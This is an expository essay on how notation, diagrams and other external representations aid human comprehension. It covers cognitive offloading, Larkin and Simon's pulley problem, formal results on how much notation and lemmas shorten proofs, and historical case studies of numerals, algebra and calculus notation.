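# Notation, Visualization and External Representations as Aids to Human Comprehension

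## What external representations are and what it means to comprehend with them

An external representation is information outside the head in a form a person can read or manipulate, such as written digits, a diagram, a dial or a screen. People use external representations to reach results they could not reach reliably, or at all, by thought alone. Most research on how they do so comes from cognitive science, though logicians, historians of mathematics and designers of computer interfaces have also studied parts of the subject.

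To multiply 73 by 27 in their heads, most people would work out 73 × 7 = 511 and 73 × 20 = 1,460, then add the results to get 1,971. No single step is hard, but while working out 1,460 they have to remember 511, the two original numbers and roughly how far they have got. Working memory, the mind's store for whatever it is using at the moment, holds only a few items at once. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch et al., 2024) includes mental arithmetic among the activities that this temporary storage supports.

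On paper the same person writes 27 under 73, then a row for 7 × 73, then a row for 20 × 73 that starts one place further left. The 511 is now on the page, so the person doesn't have to remember it, and can see which digits are in the same column and so which to add. The person still has to remember what the mark "7" means, that seven threes are twenty-one, and the order of the steps. Zhang and Patel (2006), in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, divide a longer multiplication, 965 × 273, in the same way: symbol meanings, multiplication tables and the procedure come from memory, while the shapes and positions of the digits and the layout of the partial products come from the page. The person combines the two throughout the calculation.

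Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, argue that paper is more than extra memory. Paper stores 73 × 27 just as well when it is written as LXXIII × XXVII, but the multiplication is much harder, an example of what psychologists call the representational effect. Arabic numerals line up by powers of ten, so the layout does part of the arithmetic. Zhang and Norman also draw on Norman's distinction between two ways of looking at such an aid. The task becomes easier for the person and the paper taken together, but the person alone now has a different task, made up of one-digit products, neat writing and short additions.

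The wider phenomenon is usually called cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task by changing what the mind has to process. Their examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture, which creates no external representation, and setting a phone reminder for an appointment, which does. Offloading can reduce mental work without increasing understanding. The reminder, for example, only helps its owner arrive on time.

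### Doing, verifying and comprehending

Comprehension here means a person's ability to explain a result, predict what follows if something changes, and reuse the idea elsewhere. Someone who comprehends the paper method for 73 × 27 can explain why the second row starts one place to the left (the 2 in 27 stands for twenty). They can say at once that 73 × 28 must be 73 more, or 2,044. They can also apply the idea of splitting a number into parts to algebra, or to the area of a rectangle. Comprehension in this sense is distinct from getting the answer and from establishing that the answer is right.

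A pupil who follows the recipe by rote and hands in 1,971 without looking back has done the task without verifying or comprehending it. Zhang and Norman found something similar in an experiment. Their volunteers solved versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves three objects among three places under a few rules. In one version, the experimenters left two of the rules out of the instructions because the physical set-up enforced them. Players followed those rules without trouble, but few could state them afterwards. This is decent evidence that people can act correctly on a structure they cannot explain, but weaker evidence that they understood nothing, since players who could not state the rules might still have predicted which moves would fail.

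People can also verify a result without being able to find or explain it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by reading its rows, columns and boxes, without knowing how to solve one or how the solver did it. Mathematicians can do this on a larger scale with proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A mathematician can learn from Lean that a theorem holds without having found the proof or seen why it works.

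Comprehension without the other two is perhaps the case teachers know best. A person may understand the method and explain the shifted row perfectly, but slip on a carry, write the wrong answer, 1,961, and never check it.

### The pulley problem

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) explained how a good representation makes reasoning easier even if it contains nothing new. They worked one mechanics problem twice, first from sentences and then from a diagram.

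The problem has two weights and three pulleys. The first weight hangs from the left end of a rope that passes over pulley A. The right end runs down to the second weight and carries part of it. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which goes up over pulley B, down under pulley C and back up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. Pulley C holds up the rest of the second weight. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction, and nothing moves. How many times heavier is the second weight than the first?

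Everyone to whom Larkin and Simon gave this problem reached for pencil and paper and drew a sketch. To see what the sketch was worth, they first did without it. They broke the text into 25 short statements, of the type "this weight hangs from that rope", and wrote down four rules of statics:

- If a weight hangs from one rope only, the tension in the rope equals the weight.
- A rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley.
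- A rope that holds up a pulley, or hangs from one, carries the sum of the tensions on the pulley's two sides.
- A weight that hangs from exactly two ropes equals the sum of their tensions.

Then they counted how many statements a simple reader would have to look at to apply the rules, assuming the reader looks at newly derived results first, then moves down the list in order from the last useful place. For the diagram, they noted where a solver could try a rule that does not yet apply.

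| Step | Inference (first weight = 1) | Statements checked in the list | Possible false starts in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rope holding the first weight carries 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | Across pulley A, the same rope carries 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | The rope holding pulley A carries 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | Across pulley B, that rope still carries 2 | 19 | 0 |
| 5 | Across pulley C, it still carries 2 | 14 | 1 |
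| 6 | The rope between pulley C and the second weight carries 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 | 0 |
| 7 | The second weight hangs from ropes carrying 1 and 4, so it weighs 5 | 31 | 0 |
| Total | | 138 | 3 |

The first and last steps take the most work with the list because their rules contain a negative condition. The reader must confirm that no other rope holds the weight, which means checking the whole list. In the diagram, any other rope would be visible at the weight. The remaining steps are also harder with the list, but the difference is smaller. The reader must remember a tension while looking for the statement that connects the rope to the next pulley, and match names to be certain that two statements concern the same rope. In the diagram, the next pulley is at the end of the rope. The three false starts take almost no effort because each needs a tension the solver has not yet worked out, and so fails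 at once.

Larkin and Simon's terms for this are still used. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a person can infer everything in one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, each inference is about as quick and easy in one as in the other. The list and the diagram are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. Both require the same seven inferences from the same four physics rules, but the diagram removes the searching between them.

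The figure of 138 comes from a formal model. Unlike the model, real readers remember roughly where things were, or picture the ropes as they read. Cheng (2016), in *What Constitutes An Effective Representation?*, reports that a later empirical study of the same problem still found a six-fold benefit for diagrams over sentences.

Larkin and Simon also worked through a geometry problem, in which the diagram helped more with recognition than with search. A text may describe two parallel lines and a third line that crosses them without mentioning the eight angles that result, but a proof may depend on spotting which of those are alternate interior angles. Drawing the three lines puts all eight angles on the paper without further reasoning.

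How much a representation helps depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon acknowledge that what counts as "easily" or "quickly" depends on the operations a particular person has learned. On a chessboard, an expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares running towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees some empty squares. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams. Larkin and Simon's explanation is that students get very little out of a diagram if they have not learned to draw inferences from it. They suggest that, similarly, students may learn that the forces on a resting object cancel but fail to solve problems with this principle because they never turn it into usable rules.

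A solver who reaches 5 does not necessarily comprehend the system either. One test would be to ask what happens if the right end of the first rope is tied to the floor instead of to the second weight. The tensions stay the same, but the second weight no longer hangs from the rope that carried 1, so it must now weigh 4. Seeing this from the sketch would be evidence that the solver comprehends the system.

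### Two ambitions for tools of thought

People who build such tools have wanted to hand work over to the tool or to change the operations that people themselves think with.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force that set out a research programme for interactive computing, describes both handing work over to a computer and using one to work in new ways. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined his aim as increasing people's capability to comprehend complex situations and to derive solutions. His unit of study was a person together with four kinds of aid: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He distinguished processes that happen wholly inside the person, processes that an artifact carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. He imagined an architect designing a building at a screen. The architect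 hands over calculations to the computer, which finds that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect also moves the building about, looks at it from the roadway and revises a growing set of linked notes, a way of designing that paper did not allow.

Engelbart's bolder claim was that the means people have for manipulating symbols outside their heads affect their language and their capacity for thought. He supported it with a pencil tied to a brick, which made writing slower and less precise and forced anyone in a hurry to write larger. He reasoned that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records, attempted fewer long arguments and ended up with different concepts. The demonstration shows only the effect on handwriting. The wider effects are conjecture, and Engelbart himself said only that the demonstration lent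 the hypothesis some intuitive support. He attributed the added intelligence to the whole system of person and aids, a position close to what researchers later called distributed cognition, which leaves open how much of that intelligence the person has.

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, distinguish the two ambitions more sharply. In the first, which they call outsourcing cognition, people ask a computer for an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go, and receive it. In the second, cognitive transformation, which they consider more profound, people learn to think in terms of a tool's operations. For example, practised Photoshop users think of applying the clone stamp to a layer, a thought nobody could have had before the program existed.

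Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing typefaces. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts describes each character with 40 numbers in place of 4,096 pixels. Subtracting the average of those numbers for some ordinary fonts from the average for some bold ones gives a direction that means "bolder", and the user can move any font along it. The results follow some of the principles type designers use. For instance, as a capital A thickens, its crossbar moves down so that the enclosed space stays open. But Carter and Nielsen concede that this principle is only implicit in the model. The tool never displays it, so a user can produce a well-made bold A without knowing the principle exists. They hope that people who use the tool will come to think differently about type, but they don't measure whether this happens.

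The difference between the two ambitions matters more now than it did in 1962 or 2017, because machines now produce reasoning faster than people can follow it. People can delegate the reasoning to machines, and with tools like Lean they can delegate much of the verification, but they cannot delegate comprehension in the sense used here, because it is an ability of the person. So how much can better notations, diagrams and displays help people continue to comprehend the reasoning? A six-fold benefit is large for a problem with three pulleys, but for an argument thousands of times longer, it matters whether the benefit grows with the length of the reasoning or stays at some fixed multiple.

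## Formal results on how much a change of notation can shorten

Whether the gain from a better notation grows with the length of the reasoning is partly a mathematical question, and logicians have answered that part without experiments on people. They write the same number, definition or proof in two notations and examine how the ratio of the lengths changes as the examples get bigger. If the ratio never exceeds some fixed number, the better notation gives a constant-factor gain. Some changes of notation give much larger gains. Length here means the number of symbols or steps, which is easier to measure than how well people understand them.

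### Numerals

Recording a million in tally marks takes a million strokes, but writing it as 1,000,000 takes only seven digits. The ratio of strokes to digits is 5 for ten, about 143,000 for a million, and 100 million for a billion. The number of strokes grows in proportion to the number n, while the number of digits grows with log n, increasing by one each time n becomes ten times larger.

Adding a special mark for five strokes to a tally would shorten numbers much less than place notation does. Writing a million would take 200,000 marks, and any larger number would also take about a fifth as many marks as before. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite set of extra marks does better than a constant factor in the long run. Place notation escapes this limit because it has infinitely many units, one for each power of ten. A digit's position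 shows which unit it counts, so the reader needs to learn only ten digits and one rule.

In Aksenov and colleagues' version of the comparison, a person has separate marks for 1, 10, 100 and so on, and writes 300 by repeating the mark for 100 three times. Writing 999,999 this way takes 54 marks, compared with six digits in ordinary numerals. Even so, every nine extra marks multiply the range of numbers the person can write by ten, so the range grows exponentially with the number of marks. Having a mark for every square number would shorten numbers further, to at most four marks each, because every whole number is a sum of at most four squares. But to cover the numbers up to a million, a person would have to know a thousand such marks, compared with seven for the powers of ten.

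### Definitions built on earlier definitions

Let A1 stand for two strokes, A2 for A1 written twice, A3 for A2 written twice, and so on up to A30. These thirty definitions fit on one page. If you start with A30 and keep replacing each name with its definition until only strokes are left, you get 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, strokes. A thirty-first definition would add one line and double the number of strokes.

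Mathematicians routinely use definitions to shorten expressions, usually without seeing the expanded version. Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who rebuilt much of mathematics from set theory, defined the number 1 in a footnote in 1956. Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, announced a paper on this definition titled "A term of length 4,523,659,424,929", which is the number of symbols in the definition when it is written out in full. Solovay (1998) had computed the length as about 4.5 × 10^12 symbols, with ordered pairs taken as basic, as in Bourbaki. Defining ordered pairs in terms of sets instead increased the length to about 2.41 × 10^54 symbols, so this one additional definition multiplied it by about 5 × 10^41.

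Aksenov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in mathlib, the main library of mathematics written for Lean. They measured how long each of some 460,000 definitions and theorems is as written, how long it becomes when a program unfolds everything it refers to, and how many layers of earlier entries lie beneath it. The deepest entries have about 300 layers. The typical unfolded length roughly doubles with each layer, much as in the example with strokes, while the median written length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens (words and symbols) at almost every depth. The longest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, unfolds to about 10^104 basic symbols.

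This is good evidence that exponential shortening is routine in real mathematics. But the figure of 10^104 is a poor measure of work saved, because nobody would have written out the unfolded text, which consists almost entirely of repetition.

### Lemmas

A lemma is an intermediate result that a mathematician proves once and then uses wherever it helps. Logicians call each use a cut. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that every proof in first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", in which "all" ranges over objects such as numbers, but not over their properties. His procedure, cut elimination, replaces each use of a lemma with a copy of the lemma's own proof, adapted to that case, and does the same for any lemmas in the copies until none are left. Logicians like the resulting proof because every formula in it is a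 piece of the theorem itself, apart from the particular values filled in, but the proof can be enormously long.

*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) proves this with an example that is easy to follow with small numbers. Suppose the only facts about a property called "reachable" are that 0 is reachable and that if x is reachable, so is x + 1. The task is to prove that 65,536 is reachable.

Without lemmas, the proof has to use the second fact 65,536 times, once for each step. If it skipped the step from 40,000 to 40,001, for example, everything it relied on would still be true when "reachable" means "no greater than 40,000", but the conclusion would be false.

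With lemmas, the proof can go much faster:

- Call x strong if adding 2^x to any reachable number gives another reachable number. Then 0 is strong, because 2^0 is 1. If x is strong, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. Sixteen steps therefore show that 16 is strong, and adding 2^16 to 0 shows that 65,536 is reachable.
- Call x very strong if adding 2^x to any strong number gives another strong number. By the same argument, 0 is very strong, and if x is very strong, so is x + 1. Now only four steps are necessary. They show that 4 is very strong, so 2^4 = 16 is strong, so 65,536 is reachable.

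A third definition of the same kind adds only a few lines to the proof, which can then show that 2^65,536 is reachable, again starting from 4. A proof without lemmas would need at least 2^65,536 lines, a number with 19,729 digits. In Pudlak's general result, the length of the proof with lemmas grows only as a polynomial in the number of levels, while the length of the shortest proof without them grows as a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), with another 2 for each level.

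In work published from 1979 onwards, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that removing the lemmas from some proofs lengthens them by more than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Changing the rules for handling "all" and "some" can also make a difference this large. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026), an overview of recent work, reports that even lemma-free proofs can be longer under the usual rules than under the changed ones by more than any such tower.

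Gains on this scale are rare in working mathematics. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled about 143,000 mathlib proofs and computed how long each would be without its internal lemmas. A few, with hundreds of nested lemmas, would grow by a factor of between 2^300 and 2^450. But only 17% of the proofs contained an internal lemma, and about three-quarters of those lemmas were used only once, so they saved no length. In every collection Aryal examined, reusing lemmas could halve the length of at most 2.3% of proofs.

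Aryal's count is compatible with the one by Aksenov and colleagues because Aryal looked inside single proofs, while Aksenov and colleagues followed references through the whole library. Together, the counts suggest that the large savings in practice come from hundreds of people building named results on each other's work, and only occasionally from a clever lemma inside one proof.

### Stronger logics

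Kurt Gödel was the first to study the lengths of proofs, in a short 1936 paper that compared arithmetic at different orders. First-order arithmetic has variables for numbers only, second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, and each higher order adds another level of sets. Gödel claimed that no computable function limits how much moving up one order can shorten proofs. That is, for any function f that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of length n at the higher order but only proofs longer than f(n) at the lower order.

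Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, notes that Gödel never provided a proof of his claim, which measured the length of proofs in steps. Other logicians, beginning with Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, proved a version that counts symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps.

Pudlak gives a simple argument for the symbol version, due to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Suppose we add a new axiom A to a theory of arithmetic that cannot already prove it, and some computable function limits how much longer proofs can get without A. For any statement B, the statement "A or B" has a very short proof from A. So if the old theory proves "A or B" at all, it must do so within a length that a computer can work out. The computer could then check every proof up to that length, and so decide whether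 B follows from the old theory together with the denial of A. But no program can decide such questions for arithmetic in general, so no such function exists.

George Boolos found an example that fits on a few lines, in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set out its five premises, which look like this in ordinary arithmetical notation:

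1. f(x, 1) = 2
2. f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
3. f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. This is obviously true, since 1 has D and whenever a number has D, so does the next. The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). The first three premises make f(1, y) equal to 2y, f(2, y) equal to 2^y, and f(3, y) equal to a tower of y twos. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

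A proof that uses premise 5 once for each number needs about f(5, 5) steps. First-order lemmas shorten it, but Boolos showed that any derivation in a standard textbook system of first-order logic still has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is more than the universe has room for. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the lemma needed for a short proof must refer to all properties of numbers, which first-order logic cannot do.

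Second-order logic allows a short proof that f(5, 5) has the property D. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and it passes from each number to the next, and call a number ordinary if it has every inductive property. We can easily show that f(1, y) is ordinary whenever y is. It takes a few more lines to show that if f(x, y) is ordinary whenever y is, then the same holds for x + 1. Applying that lemma four times takes us from x = 1 to x = 5, so f(5, 5) is ordinary. Since D is inductive, f(5, 5) has it. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2022) puts the length of the whole second-order derivation at a page or two.

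Definitions and lemmas shorten proofs without changing which theorems are provable, so the long and short versions are informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense. Gödel's higher orders of arithmetic also prove theorems that the lower ones cannot, so some of their advantage comes from stronger assumptions rather than notation. But an extension can shorten proofs enormously without proving anything new about the original subject. Pudlak compares standard set theory with Gödel–Bernays set theory, an extension that also covers collections too large to be sets. The two prove exactly the same theorems about sets, yet some of those theorems have proofs in the extension that are shorter by more than any exponential tower of fixed height.

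The unqualified claim that tools for thought give only constant-factor gains is therefore mathematically false. A version of it about people is still defensible, because they have to find, learn and understand the short forms.

### Texts that stay long, and short texts that don't help

There are 2^n binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−10) binary descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter than those strings. So whatever notation people agree on, fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description.

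Aksenov and colleagues prove a related result for strings in which the order of symbols matters and no other rule relates them. Naming many passages of every length shortens such strings by at most a constant factor, as long as the number of named passages grows no faster than a polynomial in their length. The gain from a notation thus depends on whether the material has structure that the notation can use.

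Probably no notation for proofs, including those nobody has invented yet, can make every tautology of propositional logic quick to prove. A tautology is a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" that is true whichever of its basic statements are true. One can always prove a tautology by checking every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra statement. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system with reasonably short proofs for all tautologies exists only if two classes of computational problem, NP and coNP, are the same. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ.

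Aksenov and colleagues conclude that the mathematics people discover and value is the small part that compresses well. Their evidence from mathlib is consistent with this, but people wrote mathlib and could hardly have included much that they couldn't shorten. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the mathematics that machines find will compress equally well.

Even where a short proof exists, someone has to find it. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how long the best possible machine would take to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He thought that if the time grew only in proportion to n or its square, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. He considered such slow growth quite possible. Buss argues that it is unlikely, because discovering mathematics is hard for people and machines alike and some of the hard parts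 can be stated as questions of exactly this form.

Finding the right notation can be harder than using it. When Benzmüller and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to automated theorem provers for higher-order logic in 2022, none could solve it unaided. Given two definitions, roughly "inductive" and "f(x, y) is ordinary", several of the programs found the lemmas and a short proof by themselves. A single combined definition also worked, and with one version a program needed only a few milliseconds. In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues automated the proof inside a proof assistant, again after people had proposed one or two definitions.

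Programs can supply some of the missing structure. The method in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) reverses Gentzen's procedure by adding lemmas to a proof that has none, which can shorten the proof exponentially. Aryal mentions a 2026 project by Fu and colleagues that reorganises machine-written proofs into reusable lemmas. Machine-written proofs do seem to have room for such savings. Aryal estimated how much each collection could save by naming repeated passages, and found that mathlib's contributors had achieved 73% of the possible saving, compared with 31% in OpenAI's published proofs. Some of the difference comes from automated routines that write repetitive steps into a proof. Among proofs that call no such routines, the figures are 86% and 55%. The estimate counts only exact repetition, so it misses general lemmas like those in Pudlak's example, which prove something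 slightly different each time they are used.

A short proof may also be hard to understand. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, wrote in 1893 that it is "easy to make a proof look short on paper" by skipping steps. He thought that this was fine for persuading readers that a theorem is true, but that they need every step written down to see why each one is evident. One entry in mathlib, about a map in topology, is seven tokens long and unfolds to 10^48 basic symbols. A topologist may understand it at a glance, while a beginner can read it and learn nothing.

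Some lemmas may be worth having even though they make a proof longer. Aryal gives the example of proving a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c. Stating a ≤ c as a separate claim lengthens the proof, since it is used only once, but it gives the reader somewhere to pause. Many of the single-use lemmas in mathlib may well have this purpose, although length measurements can't confirm it.

Finally, every definition takes time to learn, and people can keep only a limited number in mind. To follow one of the deepest entries in mathlib down to its foundations, a newcomer would have to read at least one earlier entry for each of about 300 layers. At the median lengths, that is between 15,000 and 36,000 tokens of dense formal text, and probably much more, since most entries refer to several others. This is far less than 10^104 symbols, and the reader can reuse the definitions for other theorems. But it is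 still a lot of work, and anyone who hopes better notation will let people keep up with machine reasoning has to allow time for it.

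## The historical record: numerals, algebra, calculus and Feynman diagrams

The length of a text is a poor guide to what people can do with it once they have learned to read it. There is historical evidence of what they can do, because whole professions have switched from one notation to another and left examples of their work in both.

### Numerals

It is possible to multiply LXXIII by XXVII (73 by 27) without leaving Roman numerals. Take each letter of XXVII in turn and multiply the whole of LXXIII by it:

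- X times LXXIII is DCCXXX, because multiplying by ten turns every I into X, every X into C and every L into D. The second X gives DCCXXX again.
- V times LXXIII is CCL for the L, another L for each X, and a V for each I, which makes CCLLLVVV.
- Each I gives LXXIII.

Together these numerals contain 2 Ds, 6 Cs, 5 Ls, 10 Xs, 3 Vs and 6 Is. Exchanging five Is for a V, two Vs for an X, five Xs for an L, and so on, gives MDCCCCLXXI, or 1,971.

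This method requires hardly any memorized multiplication facts. The method with Arabic numerals requires remembering 7 × 3, 7 × 7, 2 × 3 and 2 × 7, but its working takes only seven digits (511 and 1,460), compared with 32 letters with Roman numerals. In 2008 Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth examined this trade-off with a simulation. According to *The cognitive basis of arithmetic* (De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, 2010), it modelled addition and multiplication in both systems and counted every symbol read or written, every shift of attention and every fact fetched from memory. Roman numerals needed fewer facts from memory but much more handling of symbols. *Learning and understanding numeral systems* (Lengnink and Schlimm, 2010) argues that the simulation shows the Roman system has no limitation in principle for basic arithmetic. The simulation doesn't show that people would find the two systems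 equally easy, because it didn't include human errors such as losing one's place in a row of ten Xs.

Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, looked instead at how much of the work the page does. In the Greek alphabetic system, a single letter has to convey what an Arabic numeral splits between a digit's shape and its position. The letter ο means 70 and κ means 20, but nothing about the look of ο connects it with seven or with tens. Multiplying the 7 in 73 by the 2 in 27 takes five steps:

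| Step | Result | Arabic numerals | Greek numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the power of ten for each digit | Tens and tens | On the page | In the head |
| Add the powers | Hundreds | On the page | In the head |
| Find the value of each digit | 7 and 2 | In the head | In the head |
| Multiply the values | 14 | In the head | In the head |
| Attach the power to the product | 14 hundreds | On the page | In the head |

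Zhang and Norman conclude that Arabic numerals are more efficient for multiplication. However, De Cruz and colleagues mention the historian Paul Tannery, who practised calculating with Greek numerals and reported in 1882 that it took little longer than with modern ones. He was only one enthusiast and gave no details, but mental steps may become much easier with enough practice.

Place value isn't obviously easier for beginners to learn either. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, showed 204 adults sequences of invented numerals without explaining the rules. Half saw a place-value system and half a system that worked like Roman numerals. Both groups could then judge which of two numerals was larger, even for numerals they hadn't seen before, and the group with the Roman-like system did slightly better. The task didn't involve multiplication, where place value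 ought to help most.

The Romans calculated with pebbles on a board rather than on paper, and used written numerals to record numbers, the anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis told Grace East in an interview. On a counting board, counters in successive places stand for ones, tens, hundreds and so on, so people who wrote in Roman numerals were already calculating with place value. By Zhang and Norman's criteria, a board puts more of the problem outside the head than Arabic numerals do, because the user can see how many counters there are without knowing what "7" means.

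People used counting boards alongside the new numerals for a long time. PIMS's *How did the Romans Calculate?* describes a 1550 German textbook by Adam Ries that used the new numerals for each problem and its answer, such as 199 times 653 equals 129947, and left the intermediate steps as patterns on the board. Moving the counters erases those patterns, but written working remains, and Chrisomalis points out that a teacher or supervisor can then check it for errors. The clearest benefit of the new numerals may therefore have been in checking calculations rather than doing them.

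Danna's *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals* (2026) uses a catalogue of more than 1,200 arithmetic manuals to trace the numerals from Italian merchants to northern Europe, where they took nearly three centuries to become established. Merchants, schoolmasters and artisans carried them inland. Danna holds that they made complex commercial calculations easier. Chrisomalis doubts that efficiency explains the switch from Roman numerals, since he has found no written complaint about their inefficiency in western Europe before the late 17th century, long after they had gone out of general use. He puts more weight on schooling, commerce and literacy. In History Today's *A Brief History of English Numeracy*, Jessica Otis adds that printed textbooks could teach written arithmetic better than they could teach the counting board, although the board coped well with English money and its mixture of tens,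 twelves and twenties. These explanations may be compatible, because a method that people can print, learn from a book and audit is more efficient for a literate trading society, even if it is no quicker for someone who is good with counters.

### Algebra

Al-Khwarizmi, who worked in Baghdad in the ninth century, asked for a square that makes thirty-nine when added to ten of its own roots. He gave the solution as a recipe in words. He halved the number of roots to get five, multiplied five by itself to get twenty-five, and added that to thirty-nine to get sixty-four. He then took the root of sixty-four, which is eight, and subtracted the five to get three, the root of the original square.

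In modern symbols the problem is x² + 10x = 39. Adding 25 to both sides gives (x + 5)² = 64, so x + 5 = 8 and x = 3. The arithmetic steps and their order are the same, and for this one problem the symbols save only some writing.

Al-Khwarizmi also drew a figure to explain why the recipe works. It starts with a square of unknown side x. Two rectangles, each 5 wide and x long, lie along two adjacent sides, bringing the total area to 39. The three pieces form a larger square with a 5-by-5 corner missing. Filling in that corner brings the area to 64, so the larger square has a side of 8. The figure shows why the ten has to be halved, which someone who has memorised the formula may not understand. Sesiano describes such figures as characteristic of medieval Arabic algebra, in which everything, even the numbers, was written in words.

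In 1591, the French mathematician François Viète used letters for the known quantities as well as for the unknowns. He used consonants for the known quantities and vowels for the unknowns, which René Descartes replaced in 1637 with today's a, b, c and x, y, z. Letters for the known quantities turn al-Khwarizmi's recipe into a formula for every problem of its kind: if x² + bx = c, then x = √(c + (b/2)²) − b/2. Macbeth (2004) points out that the Greek mathematician Diophantus also had general methods, but could only demonstrate them on particular numbers because he had no way to write them in general.

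Al-Khwarizmi could still state some general results in words. For problems in which a square and a number equal some roots, he explained that no solution exists if the square of half the number of roots is less than the given number. He needed separate recipes for three kinds of equation that one formula now covers, but merging them takes negative numbers as well as letters, so notation only partly explains the improvement.

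Bashmakova and Smirnova (1999), in *The Literal Calculus of Viete and Descartes*, argue that the main benefit of formulas was that people could work on them mechanically, more than that they were brief. For example, replacing b with b + c in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² turns the right-hand side into a² + 2a(b + c) + (b + c)². Multiplying this out gives the expansion of (a + b + c)², and the writer never has to picture a square. Leibniz said that this kind of calculation "relieves the imagination".

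The same mechanical work can also reveal relationships. Al-Khwarizmi solved "a square and twenty-one equal ten roots" and found both answers, 3 and 7. His recipe does not show that the answers to such a problem always add up to the number of roots (here 10) and multiply to the other number (21). In symbols, a quadratic with answers r and s is (x − r)(x − s) = 0, which multiplies out to x² − (r + s)x + rs = 0. This makes the relationship obvious and lets a reader predict how the answers must change if the 21 changes.

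In 1911, the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued that by relieving the mind of work, a good notation "in effect increases the mental power of the race", and that civilisation advances by adding to the "operations which we can perform without thinking about them". His example was that ordinary people could now divide large numbers, which would have astonished a Greek mathematician. This is an argument for carrying out at least the individual steps without understanding them. Whitehead assumed that people would turn the attention they saved to harder problems. There are examples of this in algebra, but his argument doesn't guarantee it.

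Mathematicians sometimes solved hard problems before the notation for them existed. Derbyshire (2006), in *Unknown Quantity*, names two great advances in early modern algebra, the solution of the general cubic and quartic equations and the systematic use of letters. Girolamo Cardano published the solutions in 1545, before the systematic use of letters. He stated a typical cubic as "a cube and 6 things are equal to 20", as the Edward Worth Library notes.

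### Calculus

Suppose the radius of a balloon is growing by 2 cm a second. How fast is its volume growing when the radius is 10 cm? The volume is V = (4/3)πr³, and its rate of change with respect to the radius is 4πr². The chain rule combines this with the rate at which the radius changes. In Leibniz's notation,

dV/dt = dV/dr × dr/dt = 4πr² × 2 = 800π, or about 2,513 cubic centimetres a second.

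Newton put a dot over a quantity to mean its rate of change in time, so he would write V̇ = 4πr²ṙ, which is shorter and just as clear.

Leibniz's notation is easier to use than Newton's when several quantities depend on one another. The volume of a rising weather balloon depends on the air pressure, the pressure on the height, and the height on the time. So dV/dt = dV/dp × dp/dh × dh/dt, and anyone who has forgotten the rule can rebuild it by matching each denominator to the next numerator. Newton's dot doesn't name a second variable, but a follower of Newton could write V̇/ṗ for the change of volume with pressure and get the same chain from ratios of dotted letters. The two notations are therefore informationally equivalent here, but with Leibniz's the reader doesn't have to remember which rate belongs where.

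Leibniz's notation can also mislead. A student who knows only that the d's cancel will get the first derivative of a composite function right but can get the second derivative, the rate of change of the rate of change, wrong. Let y = u² and u = x³, so that y = x⁶. The second derivative is 30x⁴. Cancelling the symbols suggests that it equals d²y/du² × (du/dx)², but that product is only 18x⁴. The missing 12x⁴ comes from a second term, dy/du × d²u/dx², which the notation gives no sign of.

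*Notation And Thinking* (Lipton, 2010) repeats a common claim that British mathematicians fell behind the rest of Europe for decades because they stuck to Newton's dot notation. Some British mathematicians believed this themselves. In 1812, Charles Babbage and other Cambridge students founded the Analytical Society to promote Leibniz's notation, which entered the university's examinations in 1817.

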